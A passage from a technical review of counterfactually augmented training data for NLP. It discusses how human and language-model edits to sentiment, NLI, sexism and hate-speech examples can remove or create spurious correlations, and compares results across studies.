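The table gives false positive rates, the share of harmless messages a model flags, for messages from the training domain that mention gender (for sexism) or a social group (for hate speech).

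| Task and classifier | No edits | Concept-directed | General | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Concept-directed edits gave the highest rate in every row. The differences for hate speech are only a few messages, because that test has only about 40 harmless ones. But concept-directed edits also led to the most false positives for both sexism and hate speech on HateCheck, a separate set of difficult test cases. For hate speech, mixing the two kinds of edit reduced false positives on HateCheck without lowering the overall score, so Sen and colleagues recommend using varied edits.

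### Getting more varied edits

Joshi and He call for better ways to collect varied edits from crowd workers. One option is to prompt editors with ideas. In *CORE*, workers who saw related sentences retrieved from a large text collection wrote more varied edits than a control group. Their edits shared fewer word sequences with one another, but they also departed further from the originals, which weakens the reason for editing examples instead of writing new ones. The edits were also poor, as noted earlier, so carelessness may explain part of the gain in variety.

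Editors could also be asked for several revisions of each example, especially if each must change something different. With two labels, however, this upsets the balance that removes spurious correlations. If a negative horror review has three positive revisions, the word "horror" appears once under "negative" and three times under "positive", so it becomes a sign of a positive review. Including the original three times in the training set would fix this. The NLI data doesn't have this problem because its revisions cover both of the other labels equally.

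Experts can also give editors a fixed list of changes, as in *CONDAQA*, but the list's quality depends on how well its writers know the task. Trained experts wrote the hate speech edits, and only 23% of those change the name of a group, whereas 79% of the crowd workers' edits to sexist messages change a gendered word. The experts may have been more inventive, or there may be more ways to flip the label of a hate speech example.

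A language model can make types of edits that people neglect. *AutoCAD* (2022) gives the lack of diversity in human edits as one reason to generate edits automatically. Polyjuice, the generator that Balashankar and colleagues used, accepts requests for eight types, which are the six in Joshi and He's list plus restructured and shuffled sentences. Polyjuice does not reliably flip the label, so people still have to label the results.

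Mixing human and machine edits has had uneven results. In *People Make Better Edits*, which kept all training sets the same size, a mixture of the two gave the best fine-tuned RoBERTa model for sexism in new domains, but human edits alone were best for hate speech. The pattern was reversed for edit types, where a mixture was best for hate speech but not for sexism. Machine edits were also mislabeled more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

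*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) found a similar trade-off between quality and variety in medical images. Counterfactual versions of existing images tended to be better in quality than images sampled from a generative model. But when few labelled images were available, the counterfactuals were less diverse, and training on the sampled images gave better results.

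## New spurious patterns introduced by the edits

The counting argument for counterfactually augmented data (CAD) covers only the words that editors leave unchanged. A word that an editor inserts to flip the label appears in the revision but not in the original, so the original can't balance it. If many editors insert the same word to reach the same label, that word becomes a spurious feature, or a stronger one if it was already spurious.

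The rule against unnecessary changes makes new spurious patterns likely, because it favours the smallest edit that changes the label. To make a hypothesis false, an editor often only has to insert "not". In a made-up set of 100 entailed and 100 contradictory hypotheses, "not" appears in 10 of the entailed ones and 20 of the contradictory ones. Editors revise each hypothesis once, towards the other label. They might leave every "not" alone, or they might delete it wherever it occurs and insert it into 40 of the new contradictions.

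| Hypotheses that contain "not" | Entailed | Contradictory | Share contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Originals and revisions, "not" left alone | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Originals and revisions, "not" used as a device | 10 | 60 | 86% |

In the last row, "not" predicts contradiction better than it did before the edits. The same edits would still balance a word like "cat" if the editors left it unchanged, so a dataset can lose some artifacts and gain others. Joshi and He describe the extreme case, in which editors negate every entailed hypothesis to change its label and a model learns to rely only on negation.

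### Negation in the NLI edits

Kaushik and colleagues list the ten words their NLI editors inserted most often for each change of label. "No" is on both lists for turning a hypothesis into a contradiction and on none of the other ten. "Old" is only on the two lists for making a hypothesis neutral, probably because a photo caption rarely indicates someone's age. Most of the other frequent words, such as "man" and "playing", appear whatever the new label is.

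Editors seem to have used many of the same wording patterns as the people who wrote SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on 500,000 ordinary pairs, and it gave the correct label for 53.2% of the revised hypotheses, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. The words kept from the original hypotheses should have pointed to the old labels, which were now wrong, so the classifier's success most likely came from the words that editors had changed.

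Premise edits don't have this problem, because they leave each original hypothesis appearing once with each label. Any new link between "not" and contradiction has to come from the revised hypotheses.

Joshi and He counted the labels of hypotheses that contain "no", "not" or "n't". Contradiction was already the most common label among the originals, and adding the edits increased its share. They then trained RoBERTa separately on CAD and on the same number of ordinary pairs, and tested both models on pairs in which negation is misleading. One test uses synthetic pairs, made by adding "and false is not true" to MultiNLI hypotheses, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The other uses unaltered MultiNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a negation but don't contradict the premise. The table gives percent accuracy, with standard deviations.

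| Training data | Added phrase | Unaltered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5 ± 4.6 | 63.3 ± 3.8 |
| CAD | 49.6 ± 1.5 | 55.7 ± 4.2 |

CAD lowered accuracy by nearly eight points on both tests. The unaltered pairs are better evidence because the altered ones contain "and false is not true", which people don't write in ordinary text. But CAD also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI as a whole by 3.8 points in the same study, so about half of the drop may be unrelated to negation.

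The experiment by Huang and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. A model trained on CAD did as well as one trained on ordinary data on MultiNLI as a whole, but worse on the pairs with the added phrase. It also did worse on those pairs than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The CAD training set includes those originals, so adding about 6,600 revised pairs made the model worse at handling negation. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits amplified an association already present in the originals.

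The two studies are independent experiments, but both used RoBERTa and the same collection of human edits. They give good evidence of a negation problem in that collection, but weaker evidence about whether other editors would introduce the same problem.

### Word overlap

A model can also learn to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. Joshi and He count the overlap as high if more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, so a hypothesis of ten words or fewer qualifies only if all its words do.

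Small edits can make the word overlap between premise and hypothesis predict the label. If a premise says that a man is playing a guitar on stage, an editor can make the hypothesis "A man is playing a guitar at a wedding" entailed by deleting "at a wedding", which leaves only words that appear in the premise. To make an entailed hypothesis neutral or false, the editor usually inserts or substitutes a word from outside the premise, and in a short hypothesis, one such word is enough to end the high overlap. Consistent with this, Joshi and He found that entailment made up a larger share of the high-overlap pairs once they included the edits.

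It is harder to show that this affected the models. The usual test is HANS, a challenge set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. Its hypotheses repeat words from the premise, but many don't follow from it, as with "The doctor thanked the lawyer" after "The lawyer thanked the doctor". Joshi and He trained models on ordinary data and on CAD, and both scored below 10% on the pairs without entailment. Huang and colleagues report accuracy below 3% on similar examples and leave them out of their detailed results.

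Scores this low mean that the models predicted entailment almost every time. Training on CAD did not fix this, but a model that already fails on nearly every pair has little room to get worse, so HANS can't show whether the edits made models more likely to predict entailment.

### Whether a model can recognise an edited text

A model that can tell revisions from originals might learn separate rules for each and keep its spurious features. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell the two apart for film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for naive Bayes, 67.4% for the SVM and 50% for guessing.

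Suppose that 70% of the original reviews with the word "horror" are negative and 70% of their revisions are positive. A model that uses only that word and can't recognise revisions gets half of these reviews right. If it recognised every revision, it could predict negative for the originals and positive for the revisions, and get 70% right. With BERT's 77.3% accuracy at telling originals from revisions, it would get about 61% right, a little over half of the possible gain. Recognisable edits can therefore let a model use part of a correlation that the edits seem to have removed when only word counts are considered.

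This doesn't show that BERT used such a rule. If it had, it would probably have treated Amazon, Yelp and Twitter texts like originals, since nobody had edited them, and applied the old spurious associations to them. But CAD improved BERT's accuracy on all three.

In the NLI test, two thirds of the pairs were revisions, so labeling every pair "revised" gives 66.7% accuracy. BERT scored 64.8% on revised premises and 69.7% on revised hypotheses. These figures are reassuring, but accuracy can miss what a classifier has learned about the edits. If it gave one pair a 55% probability of being a revision and another 80%, it would label both "revised" and score no higher than the baseline.

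Edits can contain artifacts even when they are hard to recognise. In the made-up example above, 70 hypotheses contain "not" after the editors use it in their revisions, and 40 of those (57%) are revisions. The word is a weak sign that a hypothesis was edited, but it predicts the label 86% of the time. The real datasets are consistent with this. The negation problem appeared in NLI, where BERT could hardly recognise the edits, while CAD gave clearer gains on film reviews, where BERT could recognise them.

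### False alarms about sexism and hate speech

Sen and colleagues found that training on edits made BERT more likely to flag harmless messages that mention gender as sexist. They ran the same comparison for hate speech and with logistic regression. Edits made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism.

One test used messages from a new domain that contain gendered words or the names of groups. The other was HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases, some of which mention groups harmlessly. For sexism, the researchers used only the cases about women. The table gives percentages, first for ordinary training data and then for training data with edits.

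| Task and classifier | Test | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | New domain | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | New domain | 19 → 29 | 71 → 56 |
| Hate speech, BERT | New domain | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | New domain | 12 → 31 | 93 → 53 |
| Sexism, BERT | HateCheck | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | HateCheck | 32 → 60 | 65 → 32 |
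| Hate speech, BERT | HateCheck | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | HateCheck | 45 → 50 | 47 → 28 |

False positives rose in seven of the eight comparisons, by 5 to 28 points. The exception was BERT on the hate speech cases in HateCheck, where both false positives and false negatives fell. Sen and colleagues found that the improvements included statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which BERT had flagged when trained without the edits. More than half of the hate speech edits change words that express a feeling, so the model had seen many examples in which the feeling determined the label.

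Part of the increase comes from the classifiers flagging more messages of every kind. In the new domain, BERT flagged about 27% of all messages as sexist when trained without the edits and 53% when trained with them. The true share was 53%. Among the messages it flagged, the harmless share rose only from 28% to 33%. The study doesn't compare the two classifiers after adjusting them to miss equally many sexist messages. In that comparison, the one trained on edits might not have looked worse.

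Messages from the training domain give better evidence of a new artifact. On those that contain a gendered word, training on the edits raised BERT's false positives from 21% to 41%, while the share of sexist messages it missed fell only from 17% to 9%. The makeup of the sexism training set probably contributed. All the edits turned sexist messages into harmless ones, often by removing the gendered word, and these edited messages replaced half the ordinary harmless ones. The training set therefore contained fewer harmless messages about women.

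As described earlier, mixing edits to the concept itself with general edits such as negation reduced false positives in some of the tests. The amount of edited text seems to matter at least as much. In the experiments that compared types of edit, edits made up only 10% to 20% of the training data, and BERT's false positive rate on the same messages was 25% to 29%, depending on the type. These rates are all above the 21% without edits but far below 41%.

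### When edits remove or create an artifact

As explained earlier, Gardner and colleagues prove in *Competency Problems* that the only practical way to balance a set of edited texts by itself is to change about half the labels. The simplest version of their argument has two possible labels and needs two quantities for each word. Among the edited texts that contain the word, let a be the share whose original was positive. Let s be the share whose label changed, which they call the word's edit sensitivity. If a label is equally likely to change whatever it was before, the share of positive texts after editing is

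a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s = 1/2 + (a − 1/2)(1 − 2s).

Suppose a fraction a of the original examples containing a feature have a given label, and edits that keep the feature flip the label with probability s, the sensitivity. With two labels, the expected fraction with the given label after editing is a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s, which is one half if a or s is one half. With a = 0.7, flipping every label gives 0.3, which reverses the association without weakening it. The median sensitivity in the expert-edited BoolQ questions was 0.43, which would give 0.53 for the same a.

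Their formal result includes a third possibility, that editors insert each word wherever it is missing and delete it wherever it occurs, which would make no sense in real text.

The result assumes that an editor's choice of which words to change is independent of whether and how the label changes. Inserting "not" shows why human editors can't satisfy this assumption. Suppose 40 edited hypotheses contain "not". In 20 of them, the word was already there and the label stayed the same, with 10 entailed and 10 contradictory. In the other 20, the editor inserted it to create a contradiction. Now 30 of the 40 hypotheses are contradictions, even though exactly half the labels changed, in line with the rule, and "not" had no association with either label in the originals.

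Training sets that keep the originals need a different flipping rate, but in these sets too, no overall rate prevents an artifact if editors use a word only for changes in one direction.

Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't help either. Gardner and colleagues treat a word as an artifact if its share of one label exceeds

1/2 + z / (2√n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs and z sets how strict the test is. With z = 4, the threshold is 70% for a word that occurs 100 times and 52% for one that occurs 10,000 times. Even a slight preference for one device will eventually cross the line, so they expect large edited training sets to contain artifacts.

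Almost no word in the expert-edited BoolQ questions, their most encouraging example, had a significant association with an answer. This result should be read with caution because the set has only 339 questions. By the same formula, with a threshold of z = 4, a word that occurs 30 times would not count as significant even if the answer were "yes" in 80% of those questions.

A significant association may also be too weak to matter. To test whether models respond to words with such associations, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after it had been trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it and the 50 least associated. The model's average probability for the label was 7.9 to 14.7 points higher for the first group. The researchers admit that one-word inputs are unrealistic, but the result suggests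 that models learn fairly weak associations too.

### Edits as imperfect interventions

In the linear model described earlier, setting the causal feature independently of the hidden cause broke its link to the spurious feature. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for images in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*. In their model, intervening on the causal feature alone, such as the shape of a handwritten digit, is enough to break the link. Techniques that alter the whole image, for instance by pasting in patches from other images, leave the confounding in place because each patch keeps the same pairing of shape and colour.

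This supports the basic idea of CAD, but the proof assumes that the edit changes only the causal feature. Reddy and colleagues tested classifiers on digits whose colour nearly always matched the digit in training but not in testing. A plain classifier scored 69.8%. They then added training images from four kinds of generator, all meant to carry out the same intervention on shape. Accuracy then ranged from 61.3% to 80.3%, so the worst generator lowered accuracy even though the intervention was right in theory.

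Clean interventions are even harder in text. Joshi and He point out that an editor can change a sentence's meaning only by changing its words, and the new words can introduce an artifact. For example, inserting "not" into a hypothesis changes whether it is true, as intended, but also changes how often "not" occurs with the new label.

Editors can also make mistakes by misjudging how a text came about. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies edits that keep the label and change a spurious feature. Its example is a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful and ignore whether the reviewer likes the product. Straightforward reviewers, 90% of the total, write positively about products they like and negatively about ones they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about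 ones they like.

An editor who sees a positive review will assume that the reviewer likes the product, and will be right 90% of the time. To change the reviewer's opinion, the editor rewrites the review in a negative tone and keeps the helpfulness label. The classifier learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike. But a sarcastic reviewer with the opposite opinion would have written a neutral review, and no edit produces one, so the classifier could still treat neutral reviews differently.

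Mouli and colleagues prove that edits based only on the most likely context don't, in general, make a model ignore the spurious feature. They suggest showing editors several plausible contexts, either all the likely ones or a random selection weighted by probability. The proof doesn't cover edits that flip the label, but the advice may also apply to them, since editors who imagine different situations are less likely to change the text in the same way.

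### Whether the instructions are to blame

One reply is that these faults come from the instructions and not from editing itself. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence that workers copy what they see in instructions. Across 14 language-understanding datasets, an average of 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one wording pattern, and about 60% of the collected data followed it too. In Quoref, 36% of the sample questions asked for a name, and so did nearly 60% of the questions that workers wrote.

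Such a match could come from the task itself, since questions about names may be a natural way to test whether a reader can follow pronouns. To rule this out, Parmar and colleagues compared data collected with and without sample questions for two of the datasets. The main pattern was much less common when workers saw no samples.

That mechanism doesn't explain the NLI edits very well. The instructions Kaushik and colleagues published contain rules but no sample edits, so workers had no "not" to copy from them. Most of the datasets Parmar and colleagues studied are for question answering, and none consists of label-flipping edits. Workers who wrote SNLI hypotheses from scratch also used negation for contradictions, so the habit doesn't depend on editing.

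The reply is stronger if "instructions" includes the rule against unnecessary changes. Bowman and colleagues let annotators edit a copy of the premise freely, and the resulting hypotheses revealed the label much less often than hypotheses written from scratch, so editing doesn't have to increase artifacts. But the rule also keeps the spurious features fixed within each pair, which is what makes the pairs useful. Dropping it would give editors more freedom to avoid "not", but the pairs would lose that property.

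Better supervision could help, and researchers would not have to give up the rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that experts guide crowd workers towards edits that counter known shortcuts, such as adding a negation while keeping the hypothesis entailed. Gardner and colleagues recommend tracking word counts and edit sensitivity as the edits come in, and Parmar and colleagues give similar advice about wording patterns. If "no" starts to appear mostly in contradictions, the researchers can ask for different edits before the dataset is finished.

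Banning "not" would probably fail, because editors would switch to the next easiest edit, such as changing a number. Researchers would have to watch for whatever replaced it, and word counts will miss edits with no fixed wording, such as sarcasm.

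## Edits written by language models

Human editors are slow and expensive, so researchers have been trying to automate counterfactually augmented data (CAD) since at least 2020. Most systems start with an original example and a target label, and follow four steps:

1. Choose the words to change.
2. Generate replacements that fit the target label.
3. Check that the edited text now has that label, and discard it if it doesn't.
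4. Train a classifier on the originals and the remaining edits.

### The usual pipeline

*AutoCAD* follows these steps without anyone writing or labelling an edit. It trains a RoBERTa classifier on the original data and measures how much a small change in each word's vector affects the classifier's score for the correct label. It then masks a fixed percentage of the words, choosing those with the strongest effect. T5, a language model pre-trained to fill gaps in text, writes new words in their place.

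T5 first has to learn to take the label into account. For an original text x with label y and masked words z, it learns to restore the masked words by minimising

L₁ = −Σₜ log P(zₜ | earlier words of z, x − z, y),

where x − z is the text without the masked words. But the rest of the sentence may be enough to guess what is missing, so T5 could learn to ignore the label. A second loss therefore penalises it for restoring the same words when it receives a wrong label ŷ:

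L₂ = −Σₜ log(1 − P(zₜ | earlier words of z, x − z, ŷ)).

Suppose the masked word in a positive review is "captivating". If T5 still gives that word a probability of 0.8 when the label is changed to "negative", the word adds 1.61 to the second loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 0.11. On SNLI, this loss raised the label flipping rate from 42.2% to 68.6%.

The RoBERTa classifier then labels each edited text, and *AutoCAD* keeps the text only if this label matches the target.

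Each step can introduce errors. The system may choose words that don't decide the label, or miss some that do. For NLI, *AutoCAD*'s choices agreed only moderately with the words people highlighted as evidence (F1 = 0.46). T5 may fill the gaps with fluent text that doesn't fit the target label, and it can't change praise or criticism outside them. The check may miss these errors, and the final classifier then trains on wrong labels.

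### A checker with the same shortcut

The most serious problem occurs when the model that checks the edits relies on the spurious feature that the edits should neutralise. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate horror films with bad reviews, and the original is a negative review of a dull horror film. The system picks "horror" as the most influential word, the generator replaces it with "romantic", and the classifier accepts the result as positive, although the review still calls the film dull. In this pair, "dull" appears once under each label, while "horror" appears only under "negative". Training on the pair makes a model rely more on the spurious feature, "horror", and less on the causal one, "dull".

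Filtering can also strengthen an artifact while making the labels more accurate. In a made-up example, a generator writes 100 hypotheses that should contradict their premises. The classifier that filters them treats "not" as a sure sign of contradiction, so it accepts every hypothesis containing the word. Of the rest, it accepts 60% of the correctly labeled ones and 20% of the mislabeled ones.

| Generated hypotheses | Before the filter | After the filter |
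|---|---|---|
| With "not", label correct | 20 | 20 |
| With "not", label wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Without "not", label correct | 40 | 24 |
| Without "not", label wrong | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The filter seems to improve label accuracy, as the share of correct labels rises from 60% to 73%, but the share of hypotheses containing "not" also rises, from 30% to 50%.

*AutoCAD* uses one classifier both to choose the words and to check the result, and its developers acknowledge that this classifier was trained on data with spurious features. To limit the problem, they edit only examples that the classifier labels correctly. This probably helps less than it seems, because a shortcut gives the right answer on most training examples. On SNLI, for example, a model that sees only the hypothesis gets more than two thirds of the examples right.

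The developers also repeated the noise test on NLI pairs. Masking the words that the classifier had chosen lowered BERT's accuracy more than masking the others, including on out-of-distribution tests. This is some evidence that the classifier had found causal features. But in the earlier test on film reviews, masking words chosen by a similar method had the opposite effect on BERT, so such choices can't be trusted on every task.

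A checker that makes different mistakes would be safer. Balashankar and colleagues' pairwise classifier, which learned from 100 human labels, worked much better than using the original sentiment model to label the edits.

### Style transfer and Polyjuice

In the first direct comparison, edits made by programs did worse than human edits. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik and colleagues tested four style-transfer methods published between 2017 and 2020. Style transfer rewrites a text in another style, here with the opposite sentiment, and should keep the content unchanged. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent after training on film reviews.

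| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals and style transfer, 2017 method | 78.4 | 79.2 | 84.7 |
| Originals and style transfer, 2018 method | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Originals and style transfer, 2019 method | 77.2 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| Originals and style transfer, 2020 method | 71.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Originals only, same number | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |

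On Amazon, all four methods did worse than ordinary reviews. Across four classifiers and three test sets, style-transfer edits beat originals alone in 8 of 48 comparisons, two of them by less than half a point, so the paper overstates the result when it says they "often" did so. Human edits beat originals alone in all 12 of their comparisons.

Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021, is a version of the pre-trained language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on pairs of originals and edits from several datasets. According to *People Make Better Edits*, its developers found that 40% to 63% of its edits left the label unchanged, depending on the task, so people still had to label the edits even though they no longer had to write them.

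### What quantity can buy

*AutoCAD* was among the first systems to match human edits on NLI. Its developers started with 20,000 SNLI pairs and added either the existing human edits or, for each pair, one generated edit if it passed the filter. Accuracies are in percent, and the MultiNLI figures are for the half of the evaluation data whose genres also appear in the MultiNLI training set.

| Training data | BERT-base, MultiNLI | BERT-base, human-edited SNLI | RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | RoBERTa-large, human-edited SNLI |
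|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 63.0 | 61.3 | 80.1 | 73.6 |
| Originals and human edits | 66.3 | 70.9 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Originals and *AutoCAD* edits | 69.7 | 71.4 | 82.3 | 76.3 |

Neither test set has the generator's style, and the human-edited pairs should favour a model trained on human edits. They did for RoBERTa-large, but even on these pairs, BERT-base did slightly better when trained on the generated edits.

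The comparison shows that a program can make up for weaker edits by writing many more. With ten edits per pair, BERT-base reached 72.4% on MultiNLI. This doesn't mean that a generated edit is as good as a human one, since people had edited only about 1,700 of the 20,000 pairs, while *AutoCAD* could attempt them all. The comparison also lacks the baseline that was so important for judging human edits, which is training on extra unedited pairs. The developers could have added thousands of these from SNLI for free.

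### Dropping the minimal-change rule

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) questioned whether edits need to be minimal. They argued that swapping single words produces unnatural sentences and often fails to change the sentiment. In one positive review, the writer says "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it", then adds that they can't wait to buy the game for another console. An earlier automatic method changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the review positive.

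One method rewrites most of the sentence but keeps its topic. A program extracts the main concepts from the original, such as "film" or "source material". A GPT-2 model fine-tuned only on texts with the target sentiment then writes a new sentence, using a decoding procedure that strongly favours sentences containing those concepts. One variant starts from the first word of the original, and another from its longest neutral opening. For a sentence that mentions the Dreamcast, the second variant kept everything up to "I can't" and continued with "recommend it".

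The researchers trained RoBERTa-base on 8,173 sentences from film reviews. In the rows with edits, 2,203 of these sentences are edits. Accuracies are in percent, averaged over 30 runs.

| Edits in the training set | Expert contrast sets | SST-2 | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Generated from the first word | 88.2 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
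| Generated from the neutral opening | 90.0 | 92.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Human | 92.8 | 91.0 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

Models trained on the generated edits match those trained on human edits on Amazon, score less than half a point higher on Yelp, and score more than a point lower on Twitter. Without the limit on size, the lead on Yelp grew to about one point. Human edits have a clear advantage on the contrast sets, partly because people also wrote those sets, so the style is similar.

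The lead on SST-2 deserves less weight because the researchers had fine-tuned their generators on SST-2, including its test sentences, sorted by sentiment. They think it unlikely that the classifier was trained directly on any of those sentences. But the generators had learned to imitate SST-2, so their edits share the style of this test.

Training on the rewrites closest to the original sentences still gave better results on Twitter, Amazon and the contrast sets than training on the loosest rewrites of the same sentences. Removing the concept requirement altogether lowered accuracy on every test except the ordinary IMDb one.

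Blind checks of 50 edits from each source found that only about half of those written from a neutral opening had changed the sentiment. The earlier calculation for editors who miss a causal feature may explain why such data still helps. If a share m of the edits fail to change the opinion but still receive the opposite label, the opinion keeps 1 − m of its covariance with the label, while a spurious feature that stays the same in every pair keeps none. With half the edits wrong, the opinion's covariance with the label is halved but still exceeds the spurious feature's.

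### People and models edit the same abusive messages

*People Make Better Edits* compares human edits with those of Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Flan-T5 on sexism and hate speech. The researchers reused existing human edits, which crowd workers had written for sexism and experts for hate speech, and had the models edit the same messages. ChatGPT was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Flan-T5 was a much smaller open model, so the results apply to the generators of 2023.

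All the classifiers trained on equal amounts of data. Edits made up half of the data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The classifiers were then tested on three new sexism datasets, four new hate speech datasets, and HateCheck. These tests contain none of the training edits, so a model could gain little by learning a generator's style.

Training on ChatGPT's edits improved accuracy in new domains, but less than training on human edits did, especially for hate speech. RoBERTa classifiers trained on edits by Polyjuice or Flan-T5 did poorly. The comparison favours human edits in one respect, because earlier researchers had removed the invalid ones. The researchers who ran the comparison deliberately left invalid machine edits in the training data to see what a fully automatic process would achieve.

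Two of them then labelled 100 edits from each model for each task, without seeing the originals. Across the three models, 57% of the edits to sexist messages and 70% of the hate speech edits failed to flip the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%, which implies rates of about 79% and 84% for the other two models combined.

The next table gives the average number of words changed and the similarity in meaning between original and edit, where 1 means identical.

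| Editor | Words changed, sexism | Words changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The researchers conclude that Polyjuice and Flan-T5 changed too little. This fits the figures for hate speech, but for sexism Flan-T5 changed slightly more words than people did. Its problem there was that it changed the wrong words. For example, it turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is the same kind of generalisation with the sexes reversed. ChatGPT changed too much. It turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into a sentence about having no preference for female or male engineering teachers, which is harmless but almost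 a new text.

ChatGPT's hate speech edits were also easier for a classifier to learn from than human edits, as measured by how much a text helps a model predict its label. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's edits were too easy, and that human edits help more in new domains because they are closer to the border between hateful and harmless text.

### Flipping a prediction instead of a label

Much of the recent work on generated edits aims to explain a classifier rather than produce training data. These methods search for a small change that alters the classifier's prediction, whether or not the correct label changes. This is reasonable for explanation, because if replacing "horror" with "romantic" flips the prediction, the edit has exposed a shortcut. But training a model on the same edit with the new label would teach it that shortcut.

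*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents a method of this kind called iFlip. A language model edits a text, and a BERT classifier labels the result. If that label isn't the target, the language model tries again with feedback, which can be BERT's confidence, a list of the words that influenced BERT most, or the language model's own written criticism. The loop stops once BERT predicts the target label, because further revision sometimes undid the change.

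When Llama 3.3 70B was simply asked for a minimal edit, its edits changed BERT's prediction for 41.6% of news articles and 53.4% of NLI hypotheses. Written criticism raised these rates to 90.0% and 68.0%. For film reviews, some versions of iFlip changed the prediction every time.

These rates measure how often the edits change BERT's prediction, so they can't show how many of the edits have the right label. Feedback about influential words may make label errors more likely, since it directs the editor to whatever BERT relies on. Wang and colleagues report that training on the edits improved accuracy on both original test examples and human-annotated edited ones. That is better evidence than a flip rate because it doesn't depend on BERT's predictions on the generator's output.

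In their multilingual study, Wang and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two purposes, but still use the edits for training. They prompt a language model to find the words that most influence the prediction, think of replacements, and substitute them. In English, these edits flipped a multilingual BERT's prediction for 87% to 92% of topic classification examples, but for only 43% to 51% of NLI pairs. Using a larger model to write the edits helped little on English NLI, where models with 7, 27 and 70 billion parameters flipped 45.4%, 43.4% and 50.9% of predictions.

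In Swahili, the NLI rates were only 34% to 38%. Translating English edits into the other languages usually raised the flip rate, but it also changed the texts more. The researchers describe four recurring errors, which they call copy-paste (the most common), negation, inconsistency and language confusion. These errors make the uneven training results described earlier less surprising.

Two other systems from 2026, both mentioned earlier, try to improve the edits before training. Training on *Macro*'s edits improved results on ordinary test examples, so familiarity with the generator's style can't explain the gains.

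*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* checks each edit against a set of constraints. Its gain was nearly 12 points on edited pairs and 1.2 points on the ordinary test. The smaller gain is the safer estimate of what the model learned about sentiment in general, because training on edits prepares a model for edited pairs in particular.

### Edits that keep the label

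If a language model changes only a spurious feature of an example, the edited example can keep its original label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* applies this idea to medical notes and restaurant reviews. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to recognise a condition from a caregiver's writing style. To counter this, the paper adds to the training data the note that another caregiver would have written about the same patient.

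A simple request to imitate the other caregiver could go wrong. If that caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, an imitation may include blood pressure readings that the patient never had. The researchers therefore match patients by medication and laboratory results. In their main medical experiments they didn't generate text at all, but estimated the vector that represents the missing note:

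x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre).

Here xᵢ,pre represents an earlier note about patient i. Patient j is a similar patient whose final note was written by caregiver c, and the term in brackets is the change from j's earlier note to that final note. The method assumes that the change would have been the same for patient i. On notes from a different source, the method raised precision in identifying medical conditions by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

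For the restaurant experiment, the researchers started with 1,755 reviews and selected a sample in which mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. A language model then rewrote each review as if its author had been more or less inclined to describe the food, using matched reviews as examples. The table shows accuracy on the original data and on the version with the spurious correlation.

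| Training method | Original data | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting the examples | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Additional generated reviews | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Rewrites in the style of a similar review | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Rewrites that change whether food is mentioned | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Models trained on targeted rewrites scored 13 points higher than models trained on additional generated reviews, although a language model wrote both sets of text. This is unusually clear evidence that the benefit came from what the edits changed and not just from having more text.

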